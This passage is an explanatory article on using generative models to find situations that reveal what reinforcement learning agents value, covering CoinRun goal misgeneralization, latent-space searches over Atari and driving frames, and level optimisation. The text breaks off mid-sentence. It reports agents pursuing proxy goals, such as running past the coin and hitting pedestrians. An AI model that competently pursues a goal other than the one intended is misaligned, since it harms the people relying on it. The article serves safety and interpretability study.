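# Inferring what an agent values from its behaviour using generative models of its environment

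## Agents, values and generative models of environments

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. It receives observations, chooses actions, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical score called the reward. The people who train the agent write the reward, but they can't infer from it alone what the trained agent will bring about in situations that training didn't cover. To investigate this without changing the agent, an analyst can train a second network, a generative model, to produce observations like those the agent receives, then search that model for situations in which the agent predicts a high score, takes a particular action or changes its choice.

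### One small game

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game that researchers built to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right-hand end. A program generates many different levels, so memorising a few routes does not help. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the *state* $s_t$ as an image of the screen and takes an *action* $a_t$, such as running right or jumping. The game then moves to a new state. The *reward* is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. The agent's *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, which a neural network computes from the pixels.

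Many agents also learn to predict future reward, because a reward that comes only once per level gives little guidance before then. A *value estimate*, $V(s)$, is the network's prediction of the reward still to come from state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, a coin worth 10 contributes about 7.7 when it is five steps away and about 3.6 when it is twenty steps away, so an accurate estimate rises as the player approaches the coin. A *Q-value*, $Q(s,a)$, is the same prediction when the first action, *a*, is also specified.

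Agents differ in how they use these forecasts. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) studies deep Q-networks (DQNs), among other agents. A DQN has no separate policy and takes whichever action has the highest Q-value. An actor-critic agent outputs both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). The critic's forecasts guide the actor's learning, but after training the agent acts on the policy alone, so its actions may be inconsistent with the critic's forecasts.

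### Three things called value

People use the word "value" for three things: the reward function, which the designer chose and training maximised; the value estimate, which is a number the network outputs; and what an agent values in a behavioural sense, meaning the outcomes its actions tend to bring about across varied environments. On the levels where an agent trained, these usually agree, and using the word loosely does no harm there.

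Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described an actor-critic agent whose actor and critic had learned different goals. They trained it on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To see what the critic had learned, they averaged its output over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the player could walk through. If the actor had followed the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went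 through it every time, although the critic's output peaked just before it.

The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, its critic gave the highest value estimate to positions by the wall, and its behaviour amounted to moving right. The critic's estimate predicts reward and doesn't measure what the agent wants. On the training levels, an agent standing by the wall was in fact close to earning ten points. "Moves right" is also an inference. It fits the result of a test that ruled out "moves to the wall", but further tests might favour some other description over both.

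Calling such behaviour a goal, as opposed to a malfunction, needs a criterion. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through an environment. One supposes that the path comes from pursuing some reward function *R*, the other that it comes from a fixed mechanism *d* with no goal, and each adds up the probability of the path over all the candidates:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

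Here $\eta$ is the prior weight on each candidate. If the first sum is larger on average but the reward is low, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a grid small enough for exact calculation, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 0.067 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The sums become intractable in larger environments, and nobody has a good way to choose the prior over goals, so whether the CoinRun agent is pursuing a goal has to be judged from experiments like the permeable wall.

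Langosco and colleagues also tried a *saliency map*, which shows how strongly each part of an input affects a network's output, usually by computing the output's gradient with respect to each pixel. The map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which fits the other results but could hardly have established them. Saliency maps have a mixed record. Rupprecht and colleagues cite work in which they looked believable even for networks with random weights, and other work in which they wrongly explained linear models, where the right answer is known. A saliency map also needs an input, so it can only describe situations that the analyst already has.

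### From a short list of numbers to a situation

Generative models supply new situations. The two designs relevant here, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, both learn from a collection of examples how to turn a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into a sample. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the second design, calls the set of possible vectors the latent space.

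*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, which trains two networks together. For each image, an encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every entry of a latent vector, which define a distribution over possible vectors. A decoder then reconstructs the image from a vector drawn at random from that distribution. Training penalises poor reconstructions and distributions that depart from the standard normal, a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The second penalty keeps the encoder from shrinking the distributions to points or moving them far apart, so those for similar images overlap. Because the decoder must produce nearly the same image from every vector in a distribution, neighbouring vectors decode to similar images, and the output changes gradually from one image's distribution to the next. After training, decoding a vector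 drawn from the standard normal produces a new image.

*World Models* (2018), by Ha and Schmidhuber, built a generative model of a car-racing game from its frames. One network compressed each frame into a small vector and reconstructed the scene from it, losing some detail. This loss can matter a great deal if the agent acts on the missing detail. A second network learned how the game changes over time, so that the two networks together could stand in for the game.

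Generative adversarial networks have no encoder. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) described the original version, in which a generator turns random vectors into samples and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real data. The two train against each other until the discriminator cannot tell generated samples from real ones. One known failure is that the generator maps too many different vectors to the same sample. A search for situations in which to study an agent would then miss whole kinds of situation without any warning.

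The generator is a continuous function, and in experiments small steps in the latent space make small changes in the picture, although no term in the adversarial training objective directly rewards smoothness. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) trained a generator on about three million photographs of bedrooms, using latent vectors of 100 numbers, and then moved gradually from one random vector to another. Every image in between could pass for a bedroom, and in one series a room without a window gradually gained a huge one. They looked for sharp jumps, which would have suggested that the network had memorised its training photographs.

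### Searching for an input

The search method came from research on image classifiers. *Activation maximisation* means changing an input to maximise some output of a network. The analyst picks an output neuron, such as the one for "lawn mower", and starts from a random image. The analyst then computes how each pixel should change to raise the neuron's activation, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) explain in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* that images made this way show more clearly than photographs which features activate a neuron. When a photograph of a mower on a lawn activates the neuron, the grass may or may not have contributed, but if an image built from scratch to activate the neuron also contains grass, the grass probably contributed.

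Without constraints, though, the search rarely finds an image that looks like a lawn mower. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune called the resulting pictures "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). In fewer than 50 generations, an evolutionary search produced images that look like television static but that a classifier of handwritten digits labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. A classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was 21.59%, though images for 45 of the 1,000 classes still scored above 99%. A search that favoured regular patterns raised the median to 88.11%, and simple gradient ascent on the pixels also reached 99.99%.

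Their leading hypothesis concerns what a classifier learns, which is the probability of a label given an image. Learning this amounts to drawing boundaries that divide up the space of all possible images. Real photographs of starfish occupy a tiny part of that space, and the region on the starfish side of the boundary may be vastly larger. Nothing keeps a search that only climbs towards higher confidence near the photographs. The resulting images still reveal features that suffice to raise the output, such as the orange of the animal and the blue of water in the starfish images. But they do not show what the network normally receives as input when the output is high.

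Nguyen and colleagues remarked in 2014 that a model of which images are probable in the first place would help to expose the fakes, but such models did not yet work at the scale of ordinary photographs. By 2016 a usable image generator existed, and Nguyen and colleagues put it inside the search. They kept both the classifier and the generator *G* fixed, and changed only the generator's input code *y*:

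$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\big(\Phi_h(G(y))-\lambda\lVert y\rVert\big)$$

$\Phi_h$ is the activation of the chosen neuron, and the small penalty $\lambda\lVert y\rVert$ keeps the code from becoming extreme. The gradient runs from the neuron back through the image to the code. Every candidate image comes from the generator, which learned to produce realistic images, so the search mostly can't reach images that look like static.

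That remedy leaves open whether the pictures reflect the neuron or the generator. To test this, the team trained three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, half of them ordinary photographs and half spoiled. The images were spoiled by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces, by swapping the colour channels, or by blurring. The same generator then produced shuffled, miscoloured or blurred pictures for the neurons that had learned from spoiled images, and normal ones for the rest. This is good evidence that the pictures do not simply reflect the generator. It is weaker evidence that the generator can produce everything a neuron responds to, and the team chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the neuron.

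One of their side results shows how a generated example can lead to a test. The videos they synthesised for a classifier of human activities jumped incoherently from frame to frame, which suggested that the classifier did not use frame order. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the classifier's decision hardly changed.

Unconstrained search also goes wrong with game-playing agents. Rupprecht and colleagues tried it on a DQN with the usual aids (blurring, random jitter, rotations, scaling and cropping) and got fooling images far from any real game state. They then trained a generator, based on the variational autoencoder, on frames recorded while the agent played, and searched its latent space for states that maximise or minimise a target function such as a Q-value. They applied this method to Atari games and a driving simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Ha and Schmidhuber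 trained a policy inside a learned model of the video game Doom, and warns that optimisation in a learned environment exploits the quirks of a neural network. A search through a generator could exploit the same sort of flaw by finding a state that the agent rates highly but the real game never produces.

### What a successful run leaves open

On its training levels, the CoinRun agent reached coin after coin, which fits "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" equally well. Moving the coin and counting successes is not enough to distinguish these goals either. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. A player heading right runs into many coins by accident. The paper attributes the small difference to skill at avoiding monsters and lava, which is plausible, and the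 agent carried on past coins without turning back for them.

Agents can also perform equally well on ordinary levels while pursuing different things. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and reported that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level then followed them everywhere. In a maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, but no one could have predicted from its successes in training whether it would choose by colour or by shape.

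Generated situations can reveal what an agent values without the analyst having to think of the revealing case beforehand. However, they are limited by the generator's training data. A generator trained only on scenes with coins beside walls will tend to draw the two together. If a search for high-value situations produces a picture of both, the analyst can't tell which one raised the value estimate. The analyst can test this by moving the coin and leaving the wall where it is. Analysts can also study the agent's network to check whether any part of it responds to the coin, and whether changing that part changes what the agent does. Behaviour alone can't fully determine the reward function, since some different reward functions, such as one that doubles another, lead to the same behaviour in every environment an analyst could build.

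## Generating single frames that an agent rates high or low

The simplest situation to generate is a single frame of the game, with no earlier frames. Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames that trained agents rate high or low, in Atari games and in their own driving simulator, and used them to look for flaws in how the agents act. They released the work in 2019 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. The two versions have identical abstracts, and the settings and scores here come from the 2019 text.

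### Making the generator keep small details

The agent's parameters stay fixed throughout. For the Atari games, the team trained a double DQN, a DQN variant less prone to overestimating Q-values, for two million steps. They then let it play, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step, and trained the generator on 10,000 of the resulting frames. The encoder *f* turns a frame *s* into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each of 100 latent entries. The decoder *g* turns $\mu$, $\sigma$ and random noise *z* back into a frame, $\hat{s}$.

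An ordinary variational autoencoder tends to lose the details that an Atari agent needs most. The agent's input is 84 pixels square, or 7,056 pixels in all, and the ball in Pong covers only a few of them. A reconstruction without the ball is almost perfect by average pixel error and useless for playing Pong. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore trained their generator on a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathcal{L}_p(s)+\eta\,\mathcal{L}_a(s)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(s),\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

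The first part is a reconstruction error that counts some pixels more than others. Pixel by pixel, it amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_p(s)=\sum_i w_i\,(\hat{s}_i-s_i)^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{|\nabla\pi(s)_i|}{\sum_j|\nabla\pi(s)_j|}$$

where $w_i$ is the pixel's share of the agent's saliency map. Suppose the ball covers four pixels. An unweighted error gives them about 0.06% of the total weight, but if a fifth of the saliency falls on the ball, the weighted error gives them 20%. In Seaquest, a game about a submarine, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and the enemies close to it. Given the mixed record of saliency maps as explanations, the team use them only to direct the generator's effort.

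The second part, the agreement loss, compares the agent's outputs on the real frame with its outputs on the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}_a(s)=\lVert A(s)-A(\hat{s})\rVert^2$$

For a DQN, $A(s)$ is the list of Q-values. If the agent rates three actions at 1, 2 and 5 on the real frame and at 1, 2 and 3 on the reconstruction, the agreement loss is 4, however similar the two pictures look to a person. The third part of the loss is the usual penalty that keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal. Every experiment used $\eta=10^{-3}$ and $\lambda=10^{-4}$.

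### The search

With the generator trained and fixed, the analyst looks for latent distributions that minimise an energy:

$$E(x)=T\big(\pi(g(x,z))\big)+\alpha R(x)$$

*T* is the target function, and $\pi$ here is the agent's output, which for a DQN is its Q-values. Gradient descent adjusts the search variable $x=(\mu,\sigma)$. Because *x* describes a distribution, the analyst can draw new noise *z* after the search to generate related frames and see which features recur.

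*R* is the same penalty as in training, now applied to *x*. For a diagonal Gaussian it works out as

$$R(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\big)$$

which is zero for the standard normal. Moving one mean three units away from zero costs 4.5, and shrinking one spread to 0.1 costs about 1.8. The factor $\alpha$ sets how much improvement in the target is worth such a cost. With a large $\alpha$ the samples stay close to ordinary play, and with a small one the search can go further for an extreme rating. The 2019 text gives no value for $\alpha$, so a reader can't tell how unusual the published samples are by the generator's own standard.

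### Target functions

A DQN outputs one Q-value for each action, so rating a whole state high or low requires a rule for combining them. Rupprecht and colleagues call a state low in value when even the best action has a low Q-value. In a high-value state, even the worst action has a high Q-value, so one bad move would do little harm. They also search for critical states, where one action has a high Q-value and another has a low one.

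A hard maximum would pass the gradient through one action only. They use a soft maximum, which is an average weighted towards the larger Q-values:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_\beta(q)=\frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the true maximum. For Q-values of 1, 2 and 5 with $\beta=1$, the weights are about 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936, and the soft maximum is about 4.79. Reversing the sign of $\beta$ gives a soft minimum, with weights of about 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013 and a result of about 1.32. The difference between the soft maximum and soft minimum is about 3.47, compared with 4 between the true maximum and minimum.

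The signs need care, because some of the formulas in the 2019 text point the wrong way if the energy is to be minimised.

| Target | Quantity | At Q-values 1, 2, 5 | Direction the search needs | Effect of minimising the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low value, $T^-$ | soft maximum | 4.79 | down | down |
| High value, $T^+$ | soft minimum | 1.32 | up | down |
| Critical, $T^\pm$ | soft maximum minus soft minimum | 3.47 | up | down |
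| High under a random action, $S^+$ | sum of Q-values | 8 | up | down |
| Low under a random action, $S^-$ | sum of Q-values | 8 | down | up |
| One chosen action (here the third) | its Q-value | 5 | up | up |

The published pictures fit the verbal descriptions, so the slip is probably in the notation and not in the code.

According to Rupprecht and colleagues' captions, searches for high-value frames produced a point being scored in Pong, an enemy being shot in Space Invaders and an opponent being overtaken in Enduro. A critical state in Name This Game, an underwater game, showed the diver near the pipe that refills the air supply. In Kung Fu Master, the critical state had enemies on both sides and the player's health running low, so the order of attack mattered.

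A low rating is also easy to misread in Kung Fu Master, where the low-value search produced a screen with no enemies. An agent that scores by beating opponents has no points to collect there, though a person might call it the safest moment in the game. The paper describes its results as high-reward and low-reward states, although the search controls the agent's prediction of reward. A low prediction can mean danger or a lack of nearby chances to score.

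The discount factor determines how much later rewards count towards a Q-value. It was 0.95 for these agents, so a reward 60 steps away counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one. Even an accurate Q-value therefore contains almost no information about whether the agent will still be alive a hundred steps later.

### Playing through the generator

Rupprecht and colleagues measured what the generator loses by having the agent play from reconstructions instead of the real frames. A perfect generator would leave the score unchanged. They averaged each score over 20 runs.

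| What the agent plays from | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Plain variational autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Saliency-weighted loss only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the saliency weighting recovered about half of the lost points, and the agreement loss recovered the rest. In Atlantis, the plain autoencoder was already nearly good enough. In Q*bert, the agent lost more than half its score even with the full method, so the reconstructions must have omitted or distorted something it relies on. A search in Q*bert therefore can't find states that depend on that detail.

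The table omits Seaquest and the driving simulator, where the team found the flaws they discuss at most length. The test also covers only frames from ordinary play. A generator can reproduce those accurately and still produce nonsense in the parts of the latent space that a search for extreme ratings reaches.

The team also tested whether the generator merely repeats its training data. They matched each generated sample with the closest training frame and counted the pixels that differed by more than 25%. On average, a quarter of the pixels did. More than a fifth of the pixels differed in 73% of samples, and more than three tenths differed in 16%. This makes outright copying unlikely. However, a blurred copy of a familiar scene would also differ in many pixels, and the paper doesn't report, for comparison, how much real frames outside the training set differ from their closest training frames.

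The Seaquest example is easier to interpret. Rupprecht and colleagues took a generated frame and retrieved the training frame with the most similar target score. The retrieved frame showed the submarine in a similar predicament, with the enemies in different places. The generator had rearranged familiar objects, which is useful to an analyst, but it had not produced a kind of event absent from the data.

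The search failed without a generator, as the fooling images for the DQN showed. The team's untested explanation is that an agent's network learns features too simple to rebuild a frame from. An image classifier has to tell many kinds of object apart, while a Pong agent needs little more than the positions of a ball and two paddles. The method also produced reasonable images for Montezuma's Revenge, where the DQN had not learned a meaningful policy, so good images aren't evidence of a good agent.

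### The submarine that ran out of air

In Seaquest the player shoots enemies under water and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames that maximise the Q-value of each action in turn. Many of the samples showed a low oxygen meter. This makes sense for the "up" action, since going up is the only sensible move when oxygen is low, but the samples for all the other actions showed low oxygen too. The researchers concluded that the agent had not learned how important it is to surface. They ran several games to check and found that suffocation was the main cause of death, ahead of collisions with enemies.

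The agent does suffocate in its games, although the paper doesn't report the number of games or deaths. This doesn't confirm the explanation in terms of Q-values, because there are at least two others. The first is that, if the agent often suffocates, its games contain many frames with a low oxygen meter, so a generator trained on them will often draw low meters whatever the search is maximising. Comparing the samples with random draws from the same generator would show whether the search made low oxygen more common. The second explanation is the discount factor. If the air will last another 60 steps, running out of it hardly lowers an accurate prediction of discounted reward, so a high Q-value for shooting can be correct by the standard on which the agent was trained.

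In Seaquest, however, the low-value search produced a frame with no oxygen left. If both searches used the same DQN, as seems likely, its Q-values do respond to an empty tank, but it may not have learned that surfacing early prevents this. That would be a narrower flaw than ignoring oxygen altogether and would need a different fix, perhaps a longer horizon or more experience of surfacing in time.

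Rupprecht and colleagues rightly argue that reviewing a handful of samples is much easier than reviewing 10,000 frames. But they do not compare the generator with two other simple methods. An analyst could watch several games, which was enough to establish the cause of death, or sort the recorded frames by Q-value and look at the top twenty.

### Pedestrians who never stepped out

The driving experiments used an actor-critic agent trained with the A2C algorithm. The formulas for high and low value require a Q-value for every action, which such an agent normally lacks. The paper describes states where the agent expects a low return, so the experiments presumably used the critic's estimate of the return instead of Q-values.

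In the first experiment, the agent trained to drive fast without swerving or hitting pedestrians who cross the road. Its input was a stack of eight frames with depth, a greyscale image and a map that labels each pixel by object type. When the team searched for states that favour braking, moving cars and people were the most prominent features. One of the three samples shown had the agent braking on an empty road, which the team count as a flaw of a kind well known in automated driving. But they show only the first object map of each stack, so the cause of the braking could lie in another frame or in the depth channel. They also report no drive in which the agent braked needlessly.

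The second experiment used two versions of the simulator. In the training version, pedestrians crossed carefully, at traffic lights or when no car was coming, to imitate data from real roads, where people seldom run out in front of a car. Sixteen samples from the search for low-value frames showed other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The team inferred that the agent had not learned how serious hitting a pedestrian is. When they put the agent in the other version, where people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over. The paper gives no collision rate.

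The prediction came true, and for a safety engineer that counts for something. What the sixteen samples contributed to it is less clear. Write "heeds" for an agent whose value estimate drops when a collision is imminent, and "ignores" for one whose estimate does not. By Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{ignores}\mid\text{none seen})}{P(\text{heeds}\mid\text{none seen})}=\frac{P(\text{none seen}\mid\text{ignores})}{P(\text{none seen}\mid\text{heeds})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{ignores})}{P(\text{heeds})}$$

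Suppose the generator can draw imminent collisions, and that a quarter of the low-value samples would show one if the agent heeds pedestrians. The chance of seeing none in sixteen independent samples is then $0.75^{16}$, or about 1%, so their absence is strong evidence that the agent ignores pedestrians. Now suppose the generator can't draw an imminent collision because its training data contained none. The chance of seeing none is then 1 whether or not the agent heeds pedestrians, so the samples carry no information about the agent. The second case is more likely because the simulator's pedestrians are careful, so neither the agent nor the generator can have encountered many near misses.

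A driving agent that has never seen a pedestrian step into the road would probably hit some distracted pedestrians in a test, whether or not its critic's value estimate fell. It might brake too late, or its actor might not follow its critic, as happened with the CoinRun agent. The collisions therefore wouldn't show how the critic rates having a pedestrian in the car's path. An analyst could check this directly by generating a frame of that situation and reading the value estimate.

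Rupprecht and colleagues also draw a more modest conclusion, that sampled frames can expose biases in the training data. This holds up better here, because whether the agent was indifferent or the generator had never seen a near miss, the fault goes back to a simulator in which nobody stepped out. An engineer looking at sixteen frames can usefully ask where the pedestrians are, but has to think of the question, because nothing in the frames marks what is absent. Missing pedestrians are also easier to notice than missing cyclists, ice or roadworks.

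The low-value samples that did contain something call for the same caution as the empty screen in Kung Fu Master. An agent rewarded for speed will predict little reward at a red light, where it has to stop. Traffic lights may therefore appear in the low-value samples only because the agent loses time at them, and not because it associates them with danger.

### A generator trained on the agent's own play

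The conclusion about training data is justified only if the generator's frames resemble those the agent saw in training, and they may not. The Atari generators learned from 10,000 frames of a fully trained agent playing, and such an agent rarely visits situations it has learned to avoid. The better an agent is at avoiding something, the less likely this kind of search is to reveal that it does so. For example, a driver trained among distracted pedestrians might hit many of them early on and learn to slow down whenever one comes near. Its recorded drives would then contain hardly any near misses, and a generator trained on them would produce low-value samples with no imminent collisions, just like those of the driver that had never met a careless pedestrian.

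Choosing one action in ten at random adds a little variety to the frames, but it seldom leads a competent agent into very bad situations. Frames from earlier stages of training, other agents or human players would help more, as long as the agent's outputs on them are still meaningful.

The saliency weighting and the agreement loss both use the agent again, to direct the generator towards whatever changes the agent's outputs, and the scores in Pong show how much this helps. But they do little to make the generator draw correctly anything the agent ignores. If an agent's outputs didn't depend on pedestrians, the generator could blur them or leave them out with almost no increase in its loss. They would then be missing from the low-value samples, the high-value samples and random draws, so an analyst should compare all three before drawing conclusions from their absence.

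This problem affects the evidence that the Seaquest agent ignored its oxygen meter. If the agent did ignore it, the saliency weights there would be small, and the meter readings in generated frames would be unreliable. So the more the agent ignored the meter, the less one could trust the frames that led the team to suspect this flaw. The frame with no oxygen left suggests that the agent didn't ignore the meter completely, which makes the frames more credible and the flaw less severe.

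Rupprecht and colleagues include the agreement loss to prevent fooling examples, but it may not always do so. On recorded frames, it pushes the agent's response to a reconstruction towards its response to the original. The search for extreme ratings has no original frame to compare against. The generator could have learned to match the agent's responses partly through faint patterns that the agent's network detects and a person overlooks, and the search would then exaggerate those patterns. The paper does not test for this, but one could do so by recreating a generated scene in the real simulator and comparing the agent's ratings of the two versions.

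### Criticism and later methods

A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, liked the paper but objected that its demonstration was entirely qualitative and that no result showed that the insights were useful. This objection is fair for the findings about agents. The scores and pixel counts measure the generator, while the evidence for the agents' two main flaws is someone's interpretation of the pictures, followed by test runs that the paper describes only in words. The supplement reduces the risk of cherry-picking by showing four random samples for each of 44 Atari games, all made with the same settings, though the team still chose which target to show for each game.

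Researchers have since extended the idea more than they have rechecked it. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the latent space of a standard autoencoder is full of "holes", regions from which the decoder produces unrealistic states, and uses a different architecture to remove them. Its generator learns from states that the agent visits while following its trained policy, so it too lacks examples of the states the agent avoids.

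In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) trained a variational autoencoder to reconstruct the observation and, from the same latent vector, to predict outcomes such as the agent's value estimate. In three environments, this produced more valid examples, and better ones, than training on observations alone. They mainly use it to alter a given frame. The method needs only recordings of the agent's behaviour, not access to its network, but its search follows a prediction of the value estimate. Rupprecht and colleagues instead run the agent itself on every candidate frame, so the rating is the agent's own even when the frame is unrealistic.

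Yeh and colleagues also measure plausibility, which the earlier work judged mostly by eye. They decode a latent vector into a scene, pass the scene through the encoder and decoder once more, and count what has changed:

$$\text{anom}(z)=\text{odiff}\big(\text{dec}(z),\ \text{dec}(\text{enc}(\text{dec}(z)))\big)$$

Here odiff adds up the differences between two scenes. An autoencoder tends to pull odd inputs back towards the kind of data it was trained on, so a large change marks an odd scene. The search also moves the latent vector in the direction that reduces this change. In a test of the principle on 1,000 scenes from the strategy game StarCraft II and 1,000 random latent vectors, repeated passes through the autoencoder made the scenes more probable by the model's own estimate, with the largest gain on the first pass.

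The correction removes some scenes that look wrong, but it makes the problem of missing situations worse. Yeh and colleagues note that it works because the model tends to rebuild scenes from elements that appear more often in its training recordings. Their introductory example is a self-driving car that rates a street as riskier once jaywalkers appear on it. If the recordings had contained only one or two jaywalkers, the correction would tend to remove them from the scene.

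## Generating whole levels and whole episodes

### What a single frame leaves out

An agent's values, in the behavioural sense, concern outcomes. A generated frame can show what an agent rates highly at one instant, but not what happens next. When the driving agent that Rupprecht and colleagues studied braked on a road that looked empty, for example, nobody could continue the scene to see whether a car came round the corner.

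Many agents also have a memory. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next and updates it with each observation. The agent can therefore act differently on two identical frames if their histories differ. An analyst who generates only the frame has to make up the history or leave it blank. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of a CoinRun agent, used a network without memory to avoid visualising several frames at once.

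Even an agent with no hidden state can store information in its surroundings. Suppose a coloured light at the start of a corridor indicates which way to turn at the end. The agent could walk along the left-hand wall after a green light and the right-hand wall after a red one, then turn towards the nearer wall. The light that explains the turn appeared many steps earlier, so a frame from the end of the corridor shows only an agent beside a wall.

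*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) argues more broadly that too little analysis of behaviour limits insight into why agents succeed or fail. It uses methods from neuroscience and the study of animals to examine behaviour and network activity together. The Kempner Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, adds that episode length and success on subtasks also give an incomplete picture. Someone still has to choose which episodes to analyse, and a search can help.

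### Race tracks and harvest fields

The easiest way to restore the consequences of an agent's actions is to generate a level and run the real game in it. *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Everett, Cobb and colleagues, 2019) does this for two simple games. In the first, a single agent drives a particle round a track. It earns more the faster it goes, loses 0.2 points per step, and loses 300 points if it leaves the track, which also ends the episode. In the second, four agents harvest resources in a walled field and earn one point for each. Resources grow back faster near other resources, so the agents collect more in the long run if they leave some unharvested.

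The full manuscript of *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the settings. For each game, the team trained a variational autoencoder on 10,000 layouts from a hand-written level generator, with a latent vector of only ten numbers. They then searched for the vector whose layout gave the most extreme result:

$$z^*=\arg\max_z M\big(G(z),\mathcal{T}(z)\big)$$

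*G* turns the vector into a layout, $\mathcal{T}(z)$ is the set of paths the agents take through it, and *M* is whatever the analyst wants to maximise, such as the agents' total reward or its negative. The team ran each layout eight times and averaged the results.

Gradients can't pass through an ordinary game program, so the search works by trial and error. The main method was an evolution strategy, which tries 21 latent vectors at a time, keeps the best and proposes new ones near them, adjusting their spread each round. The alternative, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next vector, balancing promising regions against untried ones. The evolution strategy found tracks that were worse for the agent, but Bayesian optimisation needed only a fifth as many samples.

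A decoded track can be blurred or broken, so Everett and colleagues replaced each one with the most similar track from the game's own level generator. The agent therefore always drives on a track the game could have produced, which rules out the fooling images that can arise in searches over pixels. However, the search can't discover a new kind of track. It uses the ten latent numbers to select among tracks the generator can already make, which is useful because the generator's own settings are hard to optimise directly.

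The team rescaled all rewards to run from 0 to 1.

| | Racing | Harvesting |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 1,000 random layouts | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Worst layout found | 0.13 (many sharp corners) | 0.05 (resources scattered) |
| Best layout found | 0.99 (close to a rectangle) | 0.92 (walls removed, resources grouped) |

The search found a track on which the agent consistently crashes, though an analyst who saw only the racing average would conclude that it drives well nearly everywhere.

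The extreme scores are probably a little too extreme, because a search over noisy averages favours layouts that happened to have unusual runs. Suppose the agent crashes half the time on every track in a difficult group. The chance that it crashes in all eight runs on a given track is 1 in 256. A search through thirteen generations of 21 tracks would try 273 tracks, and on average would find about one where the agent seemed certain to crash. An analyst can correct for this by rerunning the selected layout with new random seeds and reporting only the new runs. The problem is worse in the harvest game, where results vary more between runs. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.87 to 0.13 on a track full of sharp corners.

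### Skill, opportunity and preference

Everett and colleagues searched for layouts where the agent earned high or low reward, as defined by the game's designers. This avoids relying on the critic, whose value estimate may be wrong. But reward measures how well the agent does at the designers' task, so it is the wrong quantity for learning what the agent values. A reward of 0.13 on a track shows that the agent fails there, but not whether it was pursuing something else.

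A low reward doesn't always show a lack of skill, either. In the worst harvest layout, scattered resources couldn't help one another grow back, so even perfect agents would have harvested less. Measuring competence requires a comparison with what was possible:

$$\text{shortfall}(w)=R_{\text{best}}(w)-R_\pi(w)$$

Here $R_\pi(w)$ is the agent's reward in world *w*, and $R_{\text{best}}(w)$ is the best reward that any available agent achieves there. If the best possible harvest in the scattered field were 0.06, a score of 0.05 would fall short by only 0.01. Searching for a large shortfall would therefore favour fields where the agents could have harvested much more than they did.

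To reveal a preference, the search has to find worlds in which two outcomes come apart and the agent could bring about either. Take an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. One could look for levels where it reaches the end wall and leaves the coin behind:

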